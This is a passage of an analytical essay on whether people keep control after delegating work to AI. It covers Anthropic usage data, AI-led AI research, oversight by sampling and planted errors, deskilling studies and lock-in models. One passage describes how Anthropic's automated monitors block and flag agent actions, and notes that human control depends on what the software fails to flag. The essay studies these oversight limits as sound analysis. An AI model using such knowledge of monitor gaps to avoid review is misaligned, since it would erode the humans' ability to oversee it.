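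So users don't steadily hand over more work, but the fall doesn't prove that they took work back, because Anthropic changed the product in the same period. The website's figures also cover only part of Claude's use. Anthropic's January 2026 report found that automated use still dominated in traffic from programs that businesses connect directly to Claude. Its March 2026 report found a sharp fall in automation there too, but PPC Land attributes that fall to a change in how the workflows are classified. The March report also describes programming work moving from joint use on the website to more automated use through this direct connection. That work drops out of the website's figures just as programmers start to delegate more of it.

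The definition of automation creates another difficulty, because people can hand over all of the work but very little choice. Someone who asks for a translation does this, since the original text largely determines the result. A report that Anthropic published in June 2026 uses a newer measure that is closer to delegation of choice, rating how much Claude decides on its own from 1 to 5. Translations and calculations rank lowest, while apps, games and presentations rank high. On average, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher than conversations on Anthropic's other main products, and about two-thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of exchange in the chat products, but the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt.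 The shift from helper to decision-maker may therefore depend partly on which product a person uses.

### When the work is AI research

Some of the highest figures concern AI companies' own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its programs in May. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. These figures can't show which company delegates more, because they are nineteen months apart and the companies may count differently.

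Writing code is also separate from deciding what to build. An engineer can describe a program in one page and let Claude write ten thousand lines, just as a loan officer can decide on a refusal and let software write the letter. gentic.news, summarising the same Anthropic report, says people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends. But it also says that when choices about the next step in research sessions were compared, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results don't show who makes the final decision, though they could give a research manager the same reason to delegate that the bank had when the software outperformed its officers.

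In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how far Claude runs the company's AI research. According to Mint, the measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic puts 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. The label "leads" can mislead, because a person still gives the instruction and supervises the work. But the definition doesn't specify how closely the person supervises, so the supervision could be nominal.

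All these figures come from the companies themselves, which sell AI and benefit when it looks capable. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. Outsiders can check little of what the figures claim. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The figures are reasonable evidence that AI does much more of this work than it did a year ago, but weak evidence about who controls the research.

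### Watching for exceptions

An officer can control lending without approving every loan. Chin and colleagues argue that control depends on a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The bank could apply that loop to its lending as a whole by letting the software decide ordinary loans and having people look for signs of trouble.

Suppose the software decides all 400 applications a day, and the officer picks 24 at random and checks each properly for twenty minutes. A fault then makes the software misjudge 2% of applications, or eight a day. Her sample has a 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38%, chance of including at least one of them on the first day, and a 91% chance over five days. If she had spent 72 seconds approving each of the 400 applications, she would have seen all eight every day but might have noticed none. By sampling, she will probably find the fault within a week,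 and the bank can then correct the software for everyone.

This works only if she can still judge a loan well enough to recognise the fault when she sees it, and if she can have the software stopped or changed. The bank must also be able to bear the damage done in the meantime, since the software will misjudge about 40 applications in five days.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move towards this kind of oversight. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for when they need to step in.

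The data fit that reading but don't establish it. When Claude sorted the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. In another 17% of cases Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Many interruptions therefore had little to do with catching an error, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users let through. Among businesses that connect their own programs to Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but in 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

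Anthropic also relies on software to choose which of its own agents' actions people review. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. People can read 50 cases a week carefully, but their control depends on what the software fails to flag, and a count of blocked actions doesn't measure that.

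### Telling real oversight from nominal

How often an officer overrules the software is the easiest thing to measure, but we learn little from it. Imagine that the software handles 1,000 applications and gets 30 wrong. One officer overrules it 30 times and corrects 24 of the errors. That leaves 12 wrong decisions, six that she missed and six that she introduced. Another officer also overrules it 30 times but corrects only one error, and the number of wrong decisions rises to 58. Both officers overrule the software 3% of the time. If an officer never overrules it, the software may be excellent, or she may never read the files.

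The bank therefore needs files to which it knows the right answer. It can get them by having several experienced officers judge some files without seeing the score. Repayment records aren't enough, because an applicant whom the software wrongly refused never gets a loan to repay. The bank can then attach a false recommendation to each of these files and mix them into the ordinary pile. The share that the reviewing officer catches, especially late in the afternoon, directly measures her oversight. Anthropic's planted command was a test of this kind. If she catches most false recommendations when she has twenty minutes and almost none when she has 72 seconds, the problem is her workload, but if she misses them in both cases, more time won't help.

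An officer who detects errors may still lack the power to correct them. The bank's records would show whether her decisions stand when she overrules the software, how much work each override takes, and whether officers who often overrule it get worse evaluations. Her power to stop the software is harder to judge from records, because she may never have used it. The bank could test it by feeding the software faulty data on an agreed day, without sending any letters, and recording how long it takes for somebody to halt the software and whether that person needs a manager's permission first.

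The same approach works for the board that sets the lending rules. If the board orders the software to accept more applicants without a long credit history, it has real authority to the extent that more of these applicants then get loans and someone other than the software can confirm it.

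## Lost skill and the cost of taking work back

Checking the software and taking work back from it both require officers who can still judge a loan. Deskilling, in which people lose a skill or never learn it because a machine does the work, threatens both. At the imaginary bank, lack of practice cut the value of the officers' work from 1.0 to 0.5. Real losses are harder to establish because employers rarely measure what people can do without a machine that is always available.

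### Doctors without their software

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues asked in 2025 whether doctors who get used to this help find fewer adenomas when they work without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, theirs was the only study with direct evidence on the question.

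One study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and the three months after. Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients. Given the statistical margin, the true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

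The study didn't assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also kept using the software throughout the second period, so the study can't show how the doctors would have done after a few months without it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared the work of thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Across the three phases, they performed 5,013 colonoscopies. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software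 and was 36.3% afterwards.

That last figure is higher mostly because the three less experienced doctors with the lowest rates did hardly any procedures in the final phase, not because the doctors learned. Almost none of the gain remains once the analysis allows for differences between doctors. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors also worked without the software for months, so a short dip at the start would hardly show in their average. Doctors who have the software most of the time may look less carefully without it and recover soon after it is taken away, but neither study tested this.

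### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Experiments with chatbots are larger and better controlled, but much shorter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants did 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, some had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" to get the answer. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and they did the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 alone. The second trial repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension.

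Participants could skip any problem and got the same pay regardless of how well they did, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved without AI, after AI help | Solved by control group | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
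| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't solve three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took first, without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

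Six points is still a real difference, but part of it is probably learning that never took place, since people can't have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had just practised on 11 increasingly difficult problems and saw the correct solution whenever they got one wrong, while many people in the AI group had copied their answers from the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest two further explanations. People who get answers in seconds may come to find ordinary effort unreasonably slow, and people who never struggle with a problem may not find out that they could have solved it. The first effect would reinforce itself, since each use of the AI would make the next unaided attempt feel harder. The trials didn't test either explanation, and they ended minutes after people lost access to the AI.

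How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. But participants chose how to use the AI, and their choice may have reflected how motivated they were. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the control group, though both had worked without AI. The AI can hardly explain that gap, so it may not fully explain the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers either.

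### Lasting loss and learning that never happened

Much of the evidence over longer periods concerns people who were still learning. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) cites a trial by Barcaui in which students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less 45 days later than students who had studied without it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers had to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who had AI were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on a later test of how well they understood the material.

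These people never had the skill. A bank can call an experienced loan officer back to the desk and give her some practice, but a young employee who never learned to judge a loan must start from the beginning.

The evidence is thinner for people who were already skilled. Caosun and Aral mention a year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues in which cancer specialists' judgement gradually dulled after early gains from AI. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) cites research by Volz and Dorneich in which automation of flight planning degraded the thinking skills it replaced. It also cites studies that link habitual satellite navigation with weaker spatial memory, even among expert drivers. The causation may partly run the other way, since people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use satellite navigation.

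The way AI helps people can affect how much they learn. When Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice, the students later did worse without it, but a version that guided them like a tutor did only part of that harm. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which some people received the AI's recommendation and others received an explanation but had to reach the decision themselves. The recommendations improved the decisions at hand, while the explanations also taught people something. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who asked about concepts or adapted the AI's suggestions by hand kept learning, while those who just delegated the work did not.

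At the loan desk, the equivalent would be a screen that hides the score until the officer has entered her own judgement. Caosun and Aral recommend a similar approach for law firms, with junior lawyers drafting their own analysis before they see the AI's version. This takes extra time, which an officer with 72 seconds per file doesn't have, but the bank could still do it for a small share of the files.

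An organisation can also rebuild a skill it has let go without giving up the machine that replaced it. The US Navy returned to teaching celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, after satellites had made it unnecessary for everyday use. The Navy kept using satellites, but its sailors regained a way to navigate without them. Rebuilding a skill like this requires somebody who can still teach it and somebody to pay for lessons that have no daily use.

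It is much less clear how fast people regain lost skill. The Polish study ended while the doctors still had their software, Liu and colleagues stopped after three problems, and the Norwegian doctors had no measurable loss to recover from. This gap matters because, in Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning determines whether people can go back at all.

### Why people without skill stay with the machine

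The model describes a large group of people who do the same kind of work, either unaided or with AI. A person who works unaided earns an amount equal to her skill, *s*, which is between 0 and 1. A person who uses AI earns *b*, whatever her skill. Skill rises towards 1 with unaided work and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI, both quickly at first and then more slowly.

Each person occasionally looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy how that colleague works. Copying is more likely the more the colleague earns by comparison. People don't work out beforehand what they would earn after switching, so someone who relies on AI may start working unaided like a highly skilled colleague, and only then discover that their own pay now depends on their own skill, which may be almost nothing.

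Suppose everyone is an expert and earns 1. The first person to try AI earns *b*, and her way of working spreads if *b* is above 1, the adoption threshold. Skill loss doesn't affect this threshold because nobody has lost any skill yet.

Now suppose that everyone relies on AI and has no skill left. One person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, starts working unaided. At first she earns nothing. Her skill grows as long as she keeps going. But all her colleagues use AI, and each time she looks at one of them she may give up. For unaided work to spread, each holdout must on average win over more than one colleague before she gives up. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when her skill, averaged over the time she holds out, is greater than *b*.

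That average is easy to work out if copying depends only weakly on earnings. Say that people reconsider about once a week and that skill adjusts at a rate of 0.2 per week, so that it takes about five weeks to make most of the journey. When a holdout looks at a colleague she copies him about half the time, so she gives up at a rate of 0.5 per week and lasts two weeks on average. The ratio of the two rates, *r*, is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Her average skill while she holds out is

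0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = *r* / (1 + *r*) = 0.29.

So this group goes back to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.29, although the experts took up AI only when it was worth more than 1. Between those values, both expert and dependent groups stay as they are. In most of his calculations, Lambiotte lets earnings influence copying more strongly. The least skilled holdouts then give up unaided work soonest, which leaves a more skilled group of holdouts and raises the threshold to 0.32. His simulations gave a similar result. When he placed 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users without skill, their chance of bringing the group back to mostly unaided work vanished as *b* rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

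The speed of forgetting does not affect this calculation. Experts have a skill of 1 because they practise, and people who have long relied on AI have a skill of 0, however quickly they lost their skill. The speed of relearning does matter, because the holdout must regain her skill before she gives up. If people relearn twice as fast, the return threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, and the group goes back much sooner.

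In a group where only some people use AI, the speed at which people forget skills affects how many can use it before the group tips towards full reliance. With *b* at 0.6 and relearning at its usual speed, a group whose skills have settled tips once more than 59% use AI. This threshold falls to 48% if people forget twice as fast and rises to 71% if they forget half as fast.

It also matters who has the skill. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 700 use AI and 300 don't, with *b* at 0.6. Of the 1,000, 600 are experts and 400 have no skill. By the dividing line that Lambiotte found in his simulations, the whole group returns to unaided work if the experts are the 300 non-users and 300 of the AI users. If they are 150 of the non-users and 450 of the AI users, everyone ends up using AI. The number of users and the average skill are the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ because people see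 only what non-users earn from their skill. An expert who uses AI earns no more than any other user and slowly loses the skill.

A bank where a few officers still judge loans by hand therefore has a better chance of taking lending decisions back from machines than a survey of its staff's abilities might suggest. A bank's chances are worse if the only people who can judge a loan no longer do so.

### Sixteen weeks of cheap AI

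Lambiotte also considers a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices. In a group where everyone works the same way, there is nobody different to copy, so in this version people choose a way of working at random on 2% of the occasions when they reconsider. These random choices make both states easier to leave, and the range of *b* within which either state can persist shrinks from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

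A skilled group starts with *b* at 0.6, where most people work unaided. Then *b* jumps to 1.2 for a temporary boom and drops back to 0.6. Lambiotte ran this 20 times for each boom length, with 10,000 people in each run. He counted a group as staying with AI if more than half its members still used it 400 time units after the boom. After a boom of 15 units, every group went back to unaided work. After 16 units, 30% of the groups stayed with AI, and after 17, all of them did. If people reconsider about once a week, a unit is a week, and a boom of about four months is enough to keep a group dependent for at least the following seven years.

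The boom has to last that long because AI users are rare at first and their habit takes time to spread. Users must then lose enough skill that working without AI looks unattractive when the boom ends. An expert who relied on AI for the full 16 weeks would have about 4% of her skill left. The speed of forgetting does matter here. If people forget four times more slowly, the critical length rises from 16 units to 37, and if four times faster, it falls to 11.

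This depends heavily on how short-sighted the people are. Once *b* is back at 0.6, someone with no skill who kept working unaided would earn more than her AI-using colleagues in less than five weeks. After about 11 weeks she would have made up for her lower earnings at the start, and from then on she would be ahead by up to 0.4 a week. In the model hardly anyone gets that far, because people working unaided keep seeing colleagues who currently earn more, and give up after a week or two.

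A bank can do better than this by putting all its officers back on unaided work for three months, paying them in the meantime and ignoring what the officers at the next desk earn. Lambiotte's result therefore applies better to students, freelancers and employees who choose their own tools than to an organisation that plans ahead, and he says a fuller model should include forward-looking decisions. An employer can also hire people who never lost the skill, as some firms did after automation failed, but only while such people exist.

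The time scale is also illustrative, since nobody becomes an expert loan officer in five weeks. If skill takes years to adjust and people also keep their choices for years, *r* and the threshold stay the same, but the critical boom lasts years instead of months. If skill takes years to adjust but people still reconsider every week, *r* is tiny, the return threshold is close to zero, and hardly any holdout lasts long enough to matter.

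### When everyone's work looks alike

As people use AI more, they lose skill, which makes AI more attractive to them. Frigerio and colleagues add an opposing effect. If thousands of people write with the same program, their texts start to resemble each other, which makes each text worth less wherever customers value originality. They cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated stories written with AI help more highly, but those stories were also more alike.

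In the model, AI-assisted work loses value as a larger share of people use AI, an effect called crowding. If crowding is weak, skill loss outweighs it and a group can get stuck with AI as before. If crowding is strong, the group settles into a mixture in which some people use AI and others make a living from work that is different.

Lambiotte, who arrived at a similar model independently, gives a formula for how much this helps. Without random switching, the return threshold rises by the full loss from crowding. If AI-assisted work loses 0.3 in value once everyone uses AI, the group goes back when *b*, before that loss is deducted, falls below 0.62 instead of 0.32. Once the loss exceeds 0.68, the return threshold is higher than the adoption threshold, and the outcome no longer depends on history.

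Making an AI's output more varied can make it harder for people to return to working without it, even if the output's average quality stays the same. In one calculation by Frigerio and colleagues, the group takes up AI when its benefit passes 0.96 and gives it up when the benefit drops below 0.79. When they make the AI's output more varied, the adoption threshold hardly moves, from 0.96 to 0.95, because overlap between AI users' work doesn't matter much while few people use AI. But the return threshold falls from 0.79 to 0.65, because a person who leaves AI gains less from being different when the AI's work is already varied. Frigerio and colleagues don't conclude that AI should produce monotonous work, since they changed only the variety of the output and more varied output has value of its own.

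It is unclear how far crowding applies to work like lending, where applicants don't value originality in a decision. But if all banks use similar software that wrongly rejects the same good applicants, a bank whose officers still have the skill to recognise those applicants would benefit from being different, because it could lend to them without competition.

Frigerio and colleagues also found that the conditions that protect a group from getting stuck relying on AI can make its members' skills very unequal. When people switch often between using AI and working unaided, everyone ends up with middling skill and people remain strongly drawn to AI. When people stick to their choice for a long time, those who work unaided become very good and those who rely on AI lose nearly all their skill. The experts make unaided work look attractive, so the group escapes its reliance on AI more easily. Two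 groups can have the same share of AI users (say 40%) and the same average skill (say 0.6), even though everyone in one can more or less do the work and the other is split between experts and people who can't do it without AI.

Frigerio and colleagues propose assessing a real group by comparing how long people stick to their choice with the half-life of an unpractised skill. They cite estimates of weeks to months for cognitive skills. Their model uses one half-life for both learning and forgetting because it assumes that the two happen at the same rate. Lambiotte's analysis shows that this could mislead, because a skill might fade slowly and come back within days, like riding a bicycle, or fade quickly and take years to rebuild. Data on forgetting would help to predict how easily a group becomes dependent but wouldn't determine the point at which it takes the work back.

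### A manager who sees it coming

Caosun and Aral show that a manager who perfectly foresees that the firm will lose skill may still accept the loss.

In their model, a manager decides what share of a worker's job to do with AI. The worker's skill drifts towards a level that depends on how much she practises, so if she does half her work with AI, she ends up with half her potential. In the simplest case AI helps everyone equally, whatever their skill. Output is then

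*S* + *αu* − *γu*²,

where *S* is the worker's skill, *u* the share of work done with AI, *α* what the AI contributes by itself, and *γ* a constant that makes each further use less valuable, since the easiest tasks go to the AI first.

Caosun and Aral illustrate this case with a worker whose full skill is 1, a *γ* of 1, a learning rate of 0.3 a year, an AI with an *α* of 1, and a manager who discounts the future by 10% a year. Under their formula, the manager's best choice is to use the AI for 12.5% of the work. Output rises at once from 1 to about 1.11, but the worker's skill then slowly falls to 0.875. After about seven years output drops below 1, and in the long run it settles at 0.98, slightly less than without the AI. The manager foresees this from the start, but the seven years of higher output outweigh the small permanent loss that follows, so the decision is worth about 1.6% more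 than doing without AI.

This is rational, but it becomes a problem when the person who decides isn't the one who bears the loss. In another of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay three years has 26% of the work done with AI, which leaves the worker with 75% of her potential. The worker, who plans for ten years, would choose 14% and keep 86% of her potential. The manager gets most of the gain and leaves before most of the damage, while the worker takes her weaker skills to her next job. If the gap between their interests is large enough, she is worse off over her whole career than she would have been without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap.

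These managers already know about deskilling, so telling them about it won't prevent it. Caosun and Aral suggest paying managers partly based on what their former staff can do some years later, and periodically testing workers without AI. Output figures alone can't reveal the problem, because output rises at first whenever a manager adopts AI.

The worker's loss of skill isn't necessarily permanent, however. In the simple case above, the manager's decision depends on what the AI contributes, not on the worker's remaining skill. Using AI is worthwhile only when *α* is above 0.75. If the market changed and *α* dropped to 0.7, the manager would stop using AI immediately, and the worker would regain half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years. The manager adopts and drops AI at the same threshold because this manager counts the future value of practice and doesn't wait for a holdout to succeed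 before dropping AI.

When AI replaces skill instead of helping everyone equally, a worker's starting skill again affects where she ends up. Unskilled workers gain most from AI, so they use it most and never learn, while skilled workers hardly need it and keep improving. In one example by Caosun and Aral, a worker who starts with less than a third of her potential skill ends with none, and one who starts above that reaches her full potential. A more impatient manager raises that threshold, so a worker who would have become an expert under one manager becomes dependent on AI under another. Most workers below the threshold would be beginners, so a bank that gives its software to trainees on their first day may lose its next generation of experts. Nobody would notice until the older officers retired, because the present generation would be doing better than ever.

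Their model leaves out AI that teaches, so every use of AI in it reduces skill, and it also leaves out new skills. A programmer who forgets the details of a language may become better at designing systems, and a loan officer who stops judging individual applications may learn to find faults in the software. Her new skill would be a poor substitute for the old one if the bank had to go back to lending by hand, but it might be what she needs to keep the final say on loans.

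### If the software only gets better

Researchers have not fitted any of these three models to data on real workers, so figures such as 0.29 or 16 weeks illustrate how the parts of a model fit together and are not forecasts. The payoffs are also simple. In Lambiotte's main model, an expert gets no more out of AI than a beginner does. When he lets skill improve AI-assisted work too, the range in which a group can get stuck shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05 at the strongest setting he reports, because people who lose their skill then get less out of AI as well.

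The return thresholds also matter only if the value of AI falls, so no one has a reason to test them while AI keeps improving. Caosun and Aral expect improvement to put many jobs in this position. When AI alone produces more than a worker could at her full potential, her skill can fall to zero while output stays higher than before. Whether the loss matters then depends on things output doesn't include, such as her value to other employers and her ability to tell when the AI is wrong.

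But *b* is the software's value to the user minus its price, so a price rise can lower *b* even if the software keeps improving. Suppose the software's work is worth 1.2 and an expert officer's work is worth 1. A bank full of experts will adopt the software only if the price is below 0.2. If users without skill behave as in Lambiotte's model, few will leave until *b* falls below 0.32, so the supplier could raise the price to almost 0.88. The supplier could then take most of the benefit, and the users would stay even though they would all have been better off as experts. A second supplier with equally good software would prevent this, if the bank can switch without rebuilding everything around the new software.

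## How organisations and infrastructure are built around the machine

Even if all twenty of the bank's former loan officers came back with their skills intact, they might still be unable to lend. The bank has given up the rooms where they used to interview applicants. Its application form has fields only for figures that the software can read, so an applicant has nowhere to explain why she changed jobs twice last year. Employers confirm salaries through an electronic service and no longer take calls from banks. The investors who buy the bank's loans want to see the software's score on each one.

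Each of these changes made the software cheaper to run or more useful, and none was meant to keep the officers out. But together they raise the switching cost, which is the expense and difficulty of leaving an existing arrangement, apart from the merits of the alternative. Retraining the officers does not reduce this cost, because the obstacles are in the bank's forms and offices and in the habits of other firms.

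Growth makes automation harder to reverse. A loan officer can judge only 24 applications a day. If quick answers raise the number of applications from 400 to 4,000 a day, the bank would need 167 officers to judge them, over eight times as many as it ever had. To go back, it would have to build a far larger loan desk than the old one or turn most of its customers away.

### Weizenbaum and the printing press

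Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot Eliza in the 1960s, described this process in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote that a computer becomes indispensable once people have tied it into so many parts of a structure that they can't remove it without fatally damaging the whole (quoted in Carr, *Eliza's World*, 2008). He admitted that this is almost a tautology, but used it to remind people that bringing computers into some activities may be an irreversible commitment.

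He also claimed that modern society did not need the computer to survive after the Second World War, but that American government and business adopted it so eagerly that society could no longer do without it, at least in the form that computers had helped to give society. The qualification about form matters because a bank with 400 applications a day can do without the software, but can't once the software has allowed it to grow to 4,000.

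Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, replied in *The Machine That Made Us*, a post on his blog The Technium. He copied Weizenbaum's passage and replaced "computer" with "printing". The result still reads as true. Printing, too, became so enmeshed in society that nobody could remove it, and Kelly thought that writing and the alphabet would fit equally well. He granted that people lost something each time, such as the culture of the spoken word, but believed they were better off overall. By this argument, the fact that computers are indispensable and irreversible is no reason by itself to worry about them. Kelly went further and called it a reason to celebrate, given the record of printing and writing.

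Kelly is right that dependence alone doesn't prove harm. But his substitution can't show that dependence is beneficial, because he chose technologies that most people are glad to have. The passage also reads as true with "oil" substituted, and many people who depend on oil wish they didn't. The passage is about how hard a thing is to remove, and Kelly agrees with Weizenbaum about that.

His reply also leaves out who decides. People choose what a printing press prints, so a country that can't do without presses can still print a different newspaper tomorrow, and rival parties can use the same press. Some computers are like this, including the one that fills in the bank's forms. The program that grants and refuses loans is different, because a bank that can't remove it also can't easily stop relying on its judgements.

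Even then, the bank may need something to fill the program's role more than it needs the program itself. The forms, the salary service and the investors all need some answer to each application. If the bank lets an officer type in the answer, she can make the final decision and still use everything the bank has built around the software. This no longer works if the other firms come to expect an answer within a second, or if the investors accept only a score that a program has calculated.

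### How early choices fix the outcome

As more banks use the software, other firms adapt to it, which leads more banks to use it. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the width of the track. A railway gains more from a given gauge when more of the lines it connects with use it.

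The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Adopters arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies. Half naturally prefer one technology and half the other.

Suppose ten banks choose in turn between two lending programs, A and B. Five prefer A and five prefer B. A bank values the program it prefers at 10 and the other at 8, and each existing user of a program adds 0.5 to its value. If the two groups alternate, each bank buys the program it prefers and the market splits evenly. If the five that prefer A come first, A has five users when the sixth bank arrives. That bank prefers B, which is worth 10 to it, but A is now worth 8 + 2.5 = 10.5, so it buys A, as does every bank after it. The banks and their preferences are the same in both cases, so the different outcomes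 come only from the order in which the banks choose.

The even split wouldn't last if banks kept arriving at random, because one program would eventually get five ahead by chance, after 25 arrivals on average. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* reports Arthur's general proof that, under increasing returns, eventually every newcomer chooses the same technology, whatever her preference.

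So far this does little harm, since the banks gain from sharing a program and either would do. But suppose each user adds 0.6 to B and only 0.5 to A. A still wins after the same five early arrivals. Once 100 banks use A, it is worth 58 to a newcomer that prefers B, while B, with no users, is worth 10. If those 100 banks had chosen B, it would be worth 70 to that newcomer and 68 to one that prefers A. Every bank would be better off if they all used B, but none has a reason to switch first.

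Arthur concluded that the winning technology need not be the best one, that people can't predict which will win from ordinary facts about supply and demand, and that standard taxes and subsidies may not dislodge the winner. In the example, a subsidy of a little over 0.5 would have kept the sixth bank with B, but after 100 banks have chosen A, the subsidy would have to exceed 48. Arthur also found that expectations can make this worse, because people who foresee that a technology will win have a reason to adopt it early.

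Sellers know this too. Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying that the company based its launch of the Java programming language on Arthur's ideas. A seller of lending software could likewise give the software to the first five banks for free and charge the rest.

In Arthur's model, human loan officers could be the losing technology. As more banks use software, colleges close their courses in judging loans and employers stop taking loan officers' calls, so officers become less useful even to a bank that prefers them. However, the model assumes that each adopter chooses once and never reconsiders, so it can explain why new adopters all make the same choice but not why earlier adopters keep theirs.

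### The keyboard dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the typewriter keyboard the best-known case of lock-in. Typewriter makers settled on the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, partly to stop the metal arms of early machines from jamming. Typists learned the layout that offices already had, so offices kept buying machines with that layout, even after later machines no longer jammed. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within about ten days.

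In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence for Dvorak's layout. They argued that the Navy had compared the typists badly and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved. In a later test for the US government, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice to regain their old speed, and then improved less than typists who had simply practised more on QWERTY. If Dvorak's layout was hardly better, typists lost little by staying with QWERTY.

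Liebowitz and Margolis argued more generally that large mistakes of this kind create a chance for profit. If B is worth 10 more to every bank than A, B's owner can lend it out free, pay for retraining or sign up many banks at once, and recover the cost later. And if switching costs more than it would ever gain, staying with A isn't a mistake. They therefore expected inefficient lock-in to be much rarer than David and Arthur suggested.

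This weakens the claim that people are often stuck with bad machines. It is less helpful to someone who wants to return the work to people, because the remedy requires an owner who profits from the better method. Nobody owns the practice of judging loans by hand, so nobody can collect from all the banks that would gain if it revived. One bank can still hire loan officers and win customers with them, but it can't reopen the colleges alone. Efficiency also doesn't determine who makes the final decision. A lending program may be the cheapest choice for everyone, including switching costs, and still leave a bank where nobody can overrule a refusal.

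### Why the telephone exchange took ninety years

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, needed nearly a century to replace the operators who connected its calls. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used the company's archives to find out why.

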